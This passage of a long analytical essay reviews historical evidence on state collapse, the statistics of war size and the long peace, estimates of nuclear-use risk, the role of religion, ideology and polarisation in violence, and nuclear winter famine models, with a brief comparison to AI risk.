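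A bigger problem is that the data count different kinds of events as endings. The 324 states come from a dataset that now lists more than 440. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that an entry may end with a full collapse, a coup, or a change of political form such as Rome's passage from republic to empire. Kemp also left out 30 societies because their dates or status as states were too uncertain. These include the Maya, Minoan Crete and the Indus Valley civilisation, three of the best-known cases in the study of collapse. A stricter version described by CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, counts only states that lost their independence for more than 25 years. But a conquered country can lose its independence and keep its people, farms and cities. Scheffer and colleagues therefore have good evidence about how long governments last, but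 much less about how often societies collapse.

They suggest that environmental damage, complexity, inequality and extractive institutions could each make states weaker with age, but the lifespans alone cannot show which of these did so. Larger states may also have shorter lifespans. The Kirkus review of Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* quotes an average of 326 years for all states and 155 for the largest.

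### War, internal conflict and drought together

Nobody has yet counted how often war, internal conflict and environmental stress combined to end a state. Kemp's dataset records when each state ended but not why, although Kemp plans to add causes. For now the evidence consists of case studies, and the causes overlap in most of the famous ones.

In Jehn's account, raiders from the sea, a shift in climate and food shortages struck a group of Late Bronze Age states around 1177 BC. These states depended on one another for tin and grain. Rome ran out of profitable neighbours to conquer, its elites split into factions, and its farmers overworked the land. It could then no longer resist attacks from outside. The Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Each time, population and maize harvests fell while violence rose.

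By the rule of joint causation, each of these factors may count in full as a cause. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked with Scheffer, thinks outside shocks get too much attention. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), he says droughts and catastrophes are often "just triggers" whose effect depends on conditions inside the society. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, likewise hold that external causes alone cannot fully explain a collapse.

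That is probably right, but hindsight makes it look better supported than it is. A historian who knows that a state fell will search for its weaknesses and will usually find some. Few people search as hard for the weaknesses of states that survived a drought. The case studies show that causes can combine, but they are weak evidence of how often the combination leads to collapse.

### From one state to the whole world

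When one state fell, others usually remained. The western Roman Empire broke up in the fifth century, but the eastern half lasted almost another thousand years. Jehn notes that governments often collapsed within years or decades, but populations and systems of knowledge changed over centuries, and some parts of a culture never collapsed. Today a failed state usually gets a new government within a few years, partly because other countries step in and trade continues.

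We can therefore learn little about a worldwide collapse even from 440 fallen states, since nearly all of them fell while other states carried on. The Late Bronze Age is a closer comparison because a whole network failed, but it covered only one region and most people grew their own food. Today's economy is more connected, so when Thailand flooded in 2011, factories on several continents closed for lack of parts. But modern societies also have science, rapid communication and much more wealth to respond with. It is hard to tell from history which difference matters more.

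The conquest of the Americas, Australia and Hawaii came closer to a global catastrophe than any of these collapses. Jehn reports estimates that up to 90% of the people there died and that colonial violence kept their numbers low for centuries. Historians seldom list the conquest among the great collapses, because in Europe it looked like growth. It shows that people can destroy societies across whole continents without nuclear weapons, although imported diseases caused many of the deaths.

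### How large wars can become

Nearly all the wars on record were far too small to threaten civilisation. Statisticians judge the danger from the largest ones by studying how war sizes are distributed. The distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme wars account for most of the total harm.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, uses people's heights to illustrate a heavy-tailed distribution. If Americans' heights followed such a distribution but still averaged about 1.7 metres, about 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone who measured people in random order would meet long runs of tiny people and might conclude that giants no longer existed.

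Clauset, a computer scientist, analysed 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The smallest had 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, and the largest, the Second World War, had 16.6 million. Above about 7,000 deaths, the sizes fit a power law:

chance that a war kills at least x people ∝ x^(−0.53)

On this curve, a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. Of the 51 wars above the threshold, about 15 should exceed 70,000 deaths, four or five should exceed 700,000, and one should exceed 7 million. A curve this flat has no finite average. The average for real wars is finite because the number of people is limited, but the average of past wars is a bad guide to the next war because a single war can multiply it.

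A war can become very large because it starts with intense fighting, lasts a long time or intensifies as it goes on. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, compared these possibilities in civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008 and found that escalation during a war plays a fundamental role in how large it becomes. Leaders who start a small war therefore cannot be sure it will stay small.

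We cannot use the curve to estimate how often a war would cause a worldwide collapse. Extended far enough, it implies wars with more battle deaths than there are soldiers. It also leaves out most of what would make a nuclear war so destructive, since civilians who starve after the fighting do not count as battle deaths.

### Whether large wars have become rarer

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over centuries and that war between great powers has become much less likely since 1945. Supporters of this view attribute the decline to democracy, trade, alliances and international organisations. If they are right, estimates of the danger from war based on the past two centuries are too high.

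Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb replied that the data show no trend. They argue that very large wars are so far apart in time that a few decades of relative peace are not statistically significant. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, agrees and compares belief in the "long peace" to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes.

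Clauset used simulations to test whether chance alone could explain the long peace after 1940. A war counted as large if it was in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. The simulations kept each war's starting date but drew its size at random from the sizes of all 95 wars, so the underlying risk of a large war never changed. About 62% of the simulated histories still contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940, so random variation alone could easily have produced it.

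In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) estimates that the post-war peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years after 2003, when the data end, before chance became an unlikely explanation for it. This assumes that large wars continue at the slower post-war rate. If they stopped altogether, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. They have not stopped, as Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to a war far above Clauset's threshold for a large war.

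The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019) by separating how often states start conflicts from how deadly those conflicts become. He found that states started conflicts less often after the Cold War, but he found no long-term decline and no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate.

Pinker could still be right. Large wars came about half as often after 1940 as before, and a real halving of the danger would be hard to detect with only five events. Clauset accepts that a change may have occurred but thinks it cannot have been dramatic.

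Other methods do find a change. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) estimates a break in the series of battle deaths at 1950, although 1939 and 1965 are also plausible. *Pi-Change* (2026), which covers civil and other conflicts as well as wars between states, also supports a decline in the deadliness of large conflicts. But its method uses the dates of major wars as prior information about where breaks are likely, so a break near the Second World War is not fully independent evidence. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports some evidence of a decline from 1947, but none when the analysis uses untransformed war sizes. Because the result depends on the method, it is a weak basis for confidence in a decline.

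The two sides also measure different things. Pinker often divides deaths by population. The Second World War's battle deaths were about 0.7% of the world's population at the time, but the same number would be 0.2% today, so an identical war would look less than a third as violent. Clauset objects that this treats everyone on Earth as equally likely to contribute to a war, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. That criticism is fair if the aim is to find out what drives war. But the share of humanity that dies matters more for collapse than the raw number, so Pinker's measure is useful for judging the damage.

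Taken at face value, Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War. A rough calculation shows why. A new interstate war began every 1.91 years on average, or about 52 times a century, and one war in 95 was that deadly, so the chance of at least one such war in a century is 1 − (94/95)^52, or about 42%. The estimate depends almost entirely on the Second World War, and would be very different if that war had ended in 1940.

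Even the timing of wars is uncertain. Clauset found that wars begin at a steady average rate, but *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* found that the gaps between interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2014 are heavy-tailed. If so, very long gaps are more common than a steady rate implies, and the long peace is even weaker evidence of a change.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

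Nuclear war poses a harder statistical problem because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Zero events do not imply zero risk. One standard approach goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that the risk is the same every year but unknown, and that before looking at the record we consider every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. This starting assumption is a uniform prior. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n clear years is (1 − p)^n. Weighting each possible p by how well it explains the n clear years gives

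chance of m more clear years = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

The 81 years from 1946 to 2026 passed without nuclear use in war, and 74 more remain until the end of 2100. The chance of getting through those 74 years without nuclear use is 82 ÷ 156, or about 53%, which leaves about a 47% chance of at least one use.

This looks precise but depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior implies a 50% chance of nuclear use in the very first year, which few people would have thought reasonable even in 1946. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

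| Assumption | Chance of no nuclear use, 2027–2100 |
|---|---|
| Every yearly risk from 0% to 100% equally likely | 53% |
| The same, but with 1945 counted as a year of use | 28% |
| Every yearly risk from 0% to 2% equally likely | 62% |
| Every yearly risk from 0% to 1% equally likely | 74% |

The second row changes only the starting year. One could defend leaving out 1945, when only one country had nuclear weapons and nobody could retaliate, but that is a historical judgement, not a result of the formula. The formula also treats the risk as constant, though it changes as governments sign treaties, build new weapons or fight. It leaves out close calls, which provide information about the risk that a count of zero does not.

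Survivorship bias also makes the record harder to interpret. Suppose there were 100 planets like ours, where 50 had no risk of a war that kills everyone and 50 had a 1% risk each year. After 81 years, about 22 of the dangerous planets would still have people on them. Historians on those 22 would find no such war in their records, just like historians on the safe planets. We can only observe a past that we survived, so the absence of such a war is less reassuring than it looks, though philosophers disagree about how to correct for this.

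The bias is strongest for extinction, which would leave no one to record it. If a nuclear weapon had destroyed one city in 1983, billions of people would have survived and known about it, so the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is fairly good evidence about how likely limited use is. It is much weaker evidence about the likelihood of wars that would leave few people to study them. Collapse falls in between, because by definition some people survive it.

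Nuclear weapons can also be used without causing collapse, as in 1945, when the United States destroyed two cities and civilisation continued. The risk of collapse from nuclear use is therefore the 47% multiplied by the chance that such use leads to collapse. For illustration, a chance of one in ten would put the risk by 2100 at about 5%, and a chance of one in two would put it at over 23%. The historical record contains no case from which to estimate that chance.

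### A long record and a short one

The record for AI is much shorter still. Public use of large language models became widespread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Counting four years without an AI-caused collapse, Laplace's formula gives a chance of 5 ÷ 79, or about 6%, of avoiding one until 2100. The formula would give the same 6% for any four-year-old invention, however harmless, because with so little data the result depends almost entirely on the prior, so the figure is not a finding about AI. The formula also assumes a constant risk, while the AI systems of 2026 can do many things that those of 2022 could not.

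War has killed millions, and its record shows that people are able and willing to kill on a vast scale. AI has not destroyed any society, but this does not prove that war is the greater threat, although people sometimes reason this way. The lack of a record cannot show that a new kind of danger is small, since nuclear weapons had no record in 1944 either.

The lack of a record is not a reason for alarm either. Most new technologies have not threatened civilisation, and AI's short history is consistent with either a very low risk or a high one. Researchers have to estimate the danger from theory, tests of present systems and expert judgement, all of which are easier to dispute than a count of wars.

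Even for war, the long record supports firm conclusions only about events much smaller than a worldwide collapse. The record also comes almost entirely from wars in which people decided whether to attack, escalate or stop. If governments give AI systems a large part in those decisions, the wars of the past two centuries will become a less reliable guide to future wars.

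## How far beliefs and political division cause mass violence

We cannot tell why people fought a war from its size. Many people blame religion, ideology or hatred between political parties. A belief can determine what a conflict is about, help leaders recruit fighters and allies, and keep the two sides from reaching a settlement. It can do one of these without the others. For example, a government might use religious slogans to recruit soldiers for a war over oil.

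### The Thirty Years' War

Wilson (2018), in *The 30 Years’ War (1618-48) and the Second Defenestration of Prague*, argues that the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) was not primarily a religious war, although many people think of it as the classic example of one. It was fought in the Holy Roman Empire, a large central European state in which a Catholic emperor shared power with Catholic and Protestant princes. The war began when Protestant nobles in Prague threw three of the ruling dynasty's officials out of a window. Spain, Denmark, Sweden and France later joined.

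The Thirty Years' War was partly a religious conflict. The princes of the Holy Roman Empire disputed the ownership of church lands, which made up about a seventh of the Empire. A peace treaty of 1555 had reserved these lands for Catholics in deliberately vague terms. But the lands also carried votes in the Empire's institutions and gave noble families a living for their younger sons. Alliances also crossed religious lines. Most Lutheran princes tried to stay neutral or backed the Catholic emperor, while Catholic France supported Protestant Denmark and Sweden and eventually went to war with the emperor.

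Religion helped leaders win allies more than it helped them raise soldiers. They appealed to a shared faith when they asked foreign powers for help, but no government or church called ordinary people to a holy war. In 1620 the Protestant rebels in Bohemia asked the Muslim Ottoman sultan for troops rather than arm their own peasants, who would have demanded concessions in return. Many of those who fought on were exiles who had lost their land and felt they had nothing left to lose.

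Belief also made a settlement harder, though less directly. Ferdinand II, who became emperor in 1619, had made Catholicism a test of political loyalty in his family's lands. He treated his opponents as rebels and gave their property to loyal nobles, which created the exiles. France, Sweden and the Dutch then had their own reasons to continue the war, and diplomats kept asking for one more victory before they made peace. But the religious dispute was open to compromise. The treaty of 1555 had given Lutherans legal recognition, and 63 years of peace followed. The peace of 1648 extended that recognition to Calvinists.

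Religion was a cause of the war under the rule of joint causation, as were the dispute over the Empire's constitution and the rivalry between France and Spain.

Estimates of the deaths vary widely. Wilson (2010), in *The Thirty Years War*, puts them at about 1.8 million soldiers and at least 3.2 million civilians, or at least a fifth of the Empire's people. The historian Günther Franz estimated in 1940 that Germany had lost about 40% of its rural and 33% of its urban population. Outram (2001), in *The Socio-Economic Relations of Warfare and the Military Mortality Crises*, converts this to nearly 6 million out of perhaps 15 million people. The percentages differ partly because they cover different territories, and Wilson's figures imply that the Empire had about 25 million people. Franz also measured the fall in population, which includes emigration and births prevented by the war as well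 as deaths. Critics doubted his figures, but burial records from about 850 communities suggest losses of the same order in the worst years.

Few of the dead died in battle. One estimate cited by Outram puts battle deaths at just under 200,000 across all the armies, with another 400,000 soldiers dying of disease. That total is a third of Wilson's figure for soldiers, so even the military deaths are very uncertain. Civilians died mainly from plague and hunger, because armies took food, spread infection and drove people from their homes. Religion may help explain why the war began and lasted, but the number of deaths depended much more on how armies lived off the population.

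### The 7% figure

People who deny that religion causes most wars often say that about 7% of wars were religious. The figure comes from the *Encyclopedia of Wars* (2005) by Charles Phillips and Alan Axelrod, which covers 1,763 wars. *Counting “Religious Wars” in the Encyclopedia of Wars* (2018) traces how the figure spread. People usually cite 123 religious wars, but the encyclopedia's index lists only 121 entries under that heading. The number 123 seems to come from a 2008 book by Theodore Beale, a science fiction writer known as Vox Day, who adjusted the editors' total because he thought they had made some errors. One index entry covers two wars, so the best count is 122, or 6.9%.

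The miscount hardly matters, but the way the editors classified the wars does. They list the wars in an index without explaining how they chose them. *The Myth of Religion as the Cause of Most Wars* (2023) gives the English Civil War as a hard case because people fought it over both religion and the powers of Parliament. A yes-or-no label cannot show that mix of causes, or distinguish a war about religion from one in which leaders used religion to recruit. Every war also has equal weight in the figure, so a minor revolt counts as much as the Thirty Years' War.

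Even so, it is reasonable evidence against the claim that religion causes most wars. If the editors had missed two of every three religious wars, the true share would still be only about 21%. It does not show religious wars' share of deaths, which could be much higher or lower.

### Religion in modern civil wars

Researchers now have better data, at least for recent decades. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden records armed conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths. *Disputes over the Divine* (Svensson and Nilsson, 2018) added information on religion for 1975 to 2015. It separately recorded whether the fighting parties made religious demands and whether they belonged to different religions.

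Nilsson and Svensson report in *What We Know* that religious demands were at issue in 3% of the world's active conflicts between a government and a rebel group in 1975, and in 55% in 2015. Conflicts between people of different religions did not become more common overall. The share of conflicts over religious demands rose faster than their number, because new ones began while other kinds of conflict declined.

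*Divine disputes?* (Svensson, 2008) examined all conflicts within states in the Uppsala data from 1989 to 2003, and found that those in which either side made explicit religious demands were less likely to end in a negotiated settlement. A difference in religion between the sides had no effect. This suggests that the sides' demands affect the chance of a settlement more than their religious identities do. The demands may not themselves prevent a deal, since the most uncompromising groups may also be the most likely to make them. Governments in the Philippines and Tajikistan have reached peace agreements with Islamist movements.

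Researchers disagree on whether religious conflicts kill more people than other conflicts. Toft (2012) concludes in *Religion, Terrorism, and Civil Wars* that religiously inspired violence is generally deadlier than other violence. The dissertation *Beliefs & Bloodshed* finds no difference in battle deaths. Svensson and Nilsson find that conflicts were more intense only where rebels had revolutionary Islamist aims.

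Some of this disagreement comes from how wars are classified. Toft (2021), in *Getting Religion Right in Civil Wars*, introduced a dataset of civil wars from 1945 to 2014 with at least 1,000 battle deaths. She classed 41 of these wars as centrally religious. Bormann, Cederman and Vogt (2024), in *Getting Religion Wrong*, found that her own documentation described religion's role as ambiguous or disputed in 19 of the 41. In Iraq after 2003, for example, the first insurgents were mostly former members of Saddam Hussein's secular party, and jihadists took over later. Without the ambiguous cases, the rise in religious civil wars since the Cold War is much weaker.

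Bormann and colleagues also asked whether religious divisions are more dangerous than other divisions. They paired the dominant ethnic group in each country with every other group, then estimated how differences in language and religion changed the chance of armed conflict. Language differences raised the risk in all four versions of their analysis. They were more dangerous than religious differences in two versions, and the other two showed no clear difference. This is strong evidence against the idea that religious differences are especially dangerous, but the analysis leaves out conflicts within one religion, such as those between moderates and extremists.

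Religion may still matter for recruitment. Basedau, Pfeiffer and Vüllers studied 130 developing countries from 1990 to 2010 and found more armed conflict where religious leaders called for violence, where religious groups had grievances, and where religious and other identities overlapped. In *Getting Religion?* (2007), Toft proposed that politicians in danger of losing power compete to appear more religious, which she calls "religious outbidding". Bormann and colleagues tested this in 40 countries and found no sign that an organisation with religious demands became more likely to fight as it faced more rivals with such demands.

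### Mass killing for secular ideologies

Communist and Nazi governments killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century without a religious programme. Political scientists who study mass killing disagree about how much these governments' ideologies contributed.

Benjamin Valentino, in *Final Solutions* (2004), defined mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. He argued that small groups of leaders choose it to achieve their goals, often after milder methods have failed. For example, an army that cannot find guerrillas may attack the villages that feed them. In his view, widespread hatred is neither necessary nor sufficient for mass killing, and ideology matters mainly when it gives leaders a goal that requires extreme force, such as taking the land of millions of peasants.

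Scott Straus gave ideology a larger role in *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015). The book compares Rwanda and Sudan, which had genocide or similar violence, with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, which faced armed conflict but avoided such violence. The leaders of these countries had inherited different ideas about whom the state belonged to. In Rwanda, politicians had long presented the state as belonging to the Hutu majority, whereas in Côte d'Ivoire the first president had promoted dialogue between ethnic groups. Because the book includes countries without genocide, it provides better evidence than a study of genocides alone, though the five countries also differ in many other ways.

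People who carry out mass killings may not be driven by the same ideas as their leaders. For an earlier book, Straus interviewed 210 people convicted of taking part in the Rwandan genocide. Many described fear of the advancing rebel army and pressure from other Hutus. He found less evidence of long-standing hatred of Tutsis.

Jonathan Leader Maynard tries to combine these findings in *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022). His cases are Stalin's repression, the Allied bombing of cities in the Second World War, the Guatemalan civil war and Rwanda. He argues that killers usually justify themselves with extreme versions of ordinary ideas about security, which present civilians as a threat and killing as self-defence. Some participants believe this, while others go along with it or use it to advance their careers. His account is probably more accurate than one that treats killers as either fanatics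 or cynics, but it is harder to disprove because it counts ideology as a cause even when the killers do not believe in it.

Religion and secular ideology may work in much the same way. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, cited by Bormann and colleagues, found that today's jihadist rebels closely resemble the Marxist rebels of the Cold War, who also had revolutionary aims and support from abroad.

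### War as a failure of bargaining

A rival explanation is Fearon's theory that war is a failure of bargaining, since a settlement would spare both sides the cost of fighting.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A and B amounts a and b, measured as fractions of the territory's value. If A fights, it can expect p − a on average, and B can expect 1 − p − b. Both would rather settle if A's share of the territory, x, satisfies

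p − a < x < p + b

If A has a 60% chance of winning a war against B, and the war would cause losses worth 10% of the disputed prize to A and 15% to B, both would prefer any deal that gives A between 50% and 75% of the prize to fighting. Such a range always exists because each side loses something by fighting. An explanation of war has to show why two rational leaders would fail to agree on a deal within it.

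One reason rivals fight instead of settling is that each has private information about its own strength. Suppose A thinks it has a 90% chance of winning a war over territory, while B puts A's chance at 50%. To avoid the losses of war, A would accept as little as 80% of the territory and B would offer as much as 65%, so they still cannot agree. Talking may not help, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

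The other main reason is the commitment problem. A declining state may fight now because it cannot trust a rising rival to keep its promises later. Some stakes also seem impossible to divide, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon finds this a less convincing explanation for war, because states can usually trade one issue for another, take turns or even draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, because two states could draw lots for a holy city but the loser might still fight for it.

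Beliefs still matter in bargaining theory because they can change what each side will accept. In the example, suppose that B's leaders come to see the war as a sacred duty and value fighting itself at 15% of the territory, so that b becomes −15%. A still wants at least 50%, but B will now give up no more than 45%, so no deal is possible even though both sides know their chances of winning. A belief that heretics or class enemies always lie would have a similar effect, because those who held it would not trust any promise from them. Fearon sets aside states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. He also leaves out leaders who gain from a war while their citizens suffer the harm, though he considers such cases very important in practice.

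Fearon's theory fits much of the Thirty Years' War. The church lands were divisible, the exiles had little reason to trust an emperor who had confiscated their property, and each side hoped that another victory would improve its terms. But in hindsight, historians can find private information or a doubtful promise in almost any war. Fearon shows how rational leaders can end up fighting, but not how often this happens.

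### Elite competition and unrest

Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker, which leaves out conflict within it. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, has developed a theory of how that conflict builds up. In Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, pressure for instability is the product of three quantities:

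- **Popular discontent:** (1 ÷ workers' relative wage) × share of people in cities × share aged 20–29
- **Elite competition:** (1 ÷ elites' relative income) × number of elite members per government post
- **State weakness:** (national debt ÷ GDP) × share of people who distrust the government

Relative wages and incomes are wages and incomes divided by GDP per person. When wages lag behind economic growth, more of the gains go to the wealthy and more people rise into the elite. The number of top posts grows more slowly, so more ambitious people miss out, and some may turn against the government and organise the discontented. The model multiplies the three quantities, so a 50% rise in each makes the product about 3.4 times as large.

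In 2010 Turchin predicted growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade, although unrest had been falling. He and Korotayev later checked the prediction against a database of events with more than about 100 participants. Both demonstrations and riots became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and Britain followed the same pattern.

This is a real success because the prediction went against the trend, but it is only one forecast, and Turchin helped assess it himself. Protests also rose in France, Italy and Spain, where nobody had built a full model, so a shared shock such as the 2008 financial crisis could also explain the result. Most of the unrest was peaceful. In the United States, demonstrations outnumbered riots by five to one after 2010, whereas riots had been more common in the 1960s.

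Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* argues that Turchin never makes clear who counts as a member of the elite or as someone who aspires to join it. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviewed 127 works in Turchin's field and found an imbalance between studies that apply the theory and studies that test it.

Even if the theory can detect high pressure, it may not predict what happens next. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, including Turchin, 2025) compared 168 past crises and found that consequences such as wars, epidemics and reforms did not go together in any regular way and were largely unpredictable. A high stress score is therefore a reason to expect trouble, but a poor guide to whether it will be a protest movement, a new constitution or a civil war.

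### Polarisation, democratic decline and civil war

Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people because they belong to the opposing political side. It could weaken democracy by making voters forgive their own side for breaking democratic rules. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested this in 2020 by asking Americans to choose between invented candidates, some of whom held undemocratic positions. Only a small fraction of voters put democratic principles first when that meant abandoning their party or preferred policies. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, studied a similar question with Svolik in seven European countries and found that people there understood well what democracy is, so if they tolerate violations, ignorance is probably not the reason.

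These studies show that loyalty to a party competes with loyalty to democratic rules, but not that dislike of the other party makes people accept violations of those rules. Somer and McCoy, in *Affective polarization and democratic backsliding*, consider polarisation and democratic decline strongly linked, but say it is unclear which causes the other. Wunsch, using surveys in Hungary and Poland, treats polarisation as partly a result of the decline, since opposition supporters come to dislike a government that undermines democracy. *The Role of Electoral Integrity and Winning-Losing in Magnifying Mass Affective Polarization*, Mete-Dokucu's study of 58 elections in 38 countries, likewise found more partisan dislike where elections were less fair.

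Experiments, which can separate cause from effect, have so far given little support to the idea that partisan dislike drives undemocratic attitudes. Jan Voelkel and colleagues reported in 2023 that exercises that reduced Americans' dislike of the other party did not reliably reduce their support for undemocratic candidates or political violence. The exercises were too short to undo years of hostility, so the result does not rule out a slower effect.

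The best evidence on civil war comes from comparisons between countries. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone et al., 2010) examined civil wars and other violent or undemocratic breakdowns from 1955 to 2003. Its model was over 80% accurate at distinguishing, two years ahead, countries that broke down from those that stayed stable. The risk was by far the highest in partial democracies where hostile factions competed without compromise, and much lower in full democracies.

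Because breakdowns are rare, a model with over 80% accuracy can still raise far more false alarms than correct warnings. Suppose breakdowns begin in 20 of every 1,000 country-years, and the model is right 80% of the time whether or not a breakdown begins. It would correctly flag 16 of the 20 but also raise 196 false alarms, so only about one warning in 13 would be correct. Division is a warning sign, especially where democratic institutions are weak, but most divided countries do not have a civil war.

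### From a divided country to a worldwide collapse

A civil war can destroy one country while the rest of the world carries on. To cause a worldwide collapse, political division would probably have to lead to war between nuclear-armed states or prevent governments from cooperating against a shared danger.

An internal conflict can grow into an international one, as the Thirty Years' War did when foreign powers backed different sides. Few such crises have involved nuclear weapons, and their outcomes differed. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, but nobody used one, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up those they had inherited. In 1969, during China's Cultural Revolution, Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border. Both countries had nuclear weapons, and their shared communist ideology did not prevent the fighting. These examples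 show that a crisis inside a nuclear power can be dangerous, but they are far too few to estimate how often one would lead to nuclear war.

Nuclear weapons also make war so destructive that both sides would be better off with almost any settlement, which widens Fearon's bargaining range. *The puzzle of war* lists this among the reasons why large wars have become rarer but remain possible. Political division could weaken this protection, because a rival may not know who controls the divided country's government, or may doubt that its leaders can deliver what they promise. Both effects follow from bargaining theory, but there is little direct evidence of their size.

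There are clearer examples of political division undermining international cooperation. The United States agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015 under one president and withdrew in 2018 under the next. It has also left the Paris climate agreement twice. Other governments have less reason to make concessions if they expect the next government to undo the deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that competition to build advanced AI raises the same problem of commitment. An agreement to slow that competition would be worth little if each side expected the other to abandon it.

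Political division does not always stop cooperation. In February 2021, four weeks after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, the United States and Russia extended their main nuclear arms treaty for five years. A failed agreement is a risk factor in Ord's sense, because it kills nobody by itself but makes a war, a pandemic or an AI catastrophe more likely or harder to contain.

Whether a nuclear war led to worldwide collapse would depend more on what it did to food supplies, public health and trade than on why people fought. In the Thirty Years' War, hunger and disease killed far more people than battle did, and the same could be true of a nuclear war.

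## How much damage each threat could physically do

In the largest estimates of deaths from a nuclear war, most of the victims starve, many of them in countries that were not bombed. These estimates come from a chain of models in which burning cities send soot high into the atmosphere, the soot blocks sunlight, and crops fail in the cold. Researchers have argued about this cooling, called nuclear winter, since the early 1980s, mostly over how the cities would burn.

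### From warheads to famine

Anyone modelling a nuclear war has to assume how many warheads explode, how powerful they are and what they hit. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled six wars. In five of them, India and Pakistan explode between 100 and 500 warheads over cities. In the sixth, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and 4,400 warheads explode.

The next step is to estimate how much soot the fires would send up. In simplified form:

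soot in the upper atmosphere = area burned × fuel per square kilometre × share of fuel that burns × soot per tonne of burned fuel × share that rain does not remove

*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) explains how modellers estimated the soot from the smallest war, in which each side drops 50 bombs about as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. They assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima. They had little local data on fuel, so they took figures from rich countries, adjusted them for population density and halved them. They also assumed that rain would remove a fifth of the soot. This gave an estimate of about 5 million tonnes of soot. The estimate comes from multiplying five terms, so errors in them can compound. If all five were double their true values, the true amount of soot would be 1/32 of the estimate.

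The height of the soot matters as much as its quantity. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but above the weather, roughly 12 kilometres up, it can stay for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises and carries the soot higher. Smoke from large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose this way, which supports this part of the theory. But those fires sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest nuclear scenario.

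In a climate model, 5 million tonnes of soot lowers the average temperature over farmland by up to 1.5 °C, and 150 million tonnes lowers it by up to 14.8 °C within a year or two. For comparison, the world was about 5 °C colder during the last ice age than it is now.

Xia and colleagues fed these changes into a model of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans. In the smallest war, the calories from these crops fall by 7% over the first five years, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961. In the largest war, they fall by about 90% after three or four years. Fish cannot make up the difference, because wild sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the calories people eat.

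The last step is to estimate how many people would die from the calorie shortfall. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food, that people finish all stored food in the first year, and that they eat half of the grain now fed to animals. They also assumed that each country gives 1,911 calories a day to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Power of each (thousand tonnes of TNT) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
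|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The calculation uses the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, so the largest war leaves about 80% of humanity without food.

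The assumption about trade has a very large effect. Xia and colleagues find that even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if countries shared it equally, households wasted none, and people ate all the crops now fed to animals. Otherwise, 2.5 billion people would starve in that scenario. Whether people starve at that level therefore depends on politics as well as on the cold. With 150 million tonnes, sharing would not be enough, because the world would have less than a third of its normal calories.

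The model also leaves out ways people could adapt, such as planting hardier crops, building greenhouses or growing food that needs little light. Other omissions make the estimates too low. After a war, farmers would lack fuel and fertiliser, and some land would be radioactive. More ultraviolet light would reach the ground once the soot began to clear, because hot soot destroys ozone. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites a simulation in which the largest war destroys up to 75% of the world's ozone.

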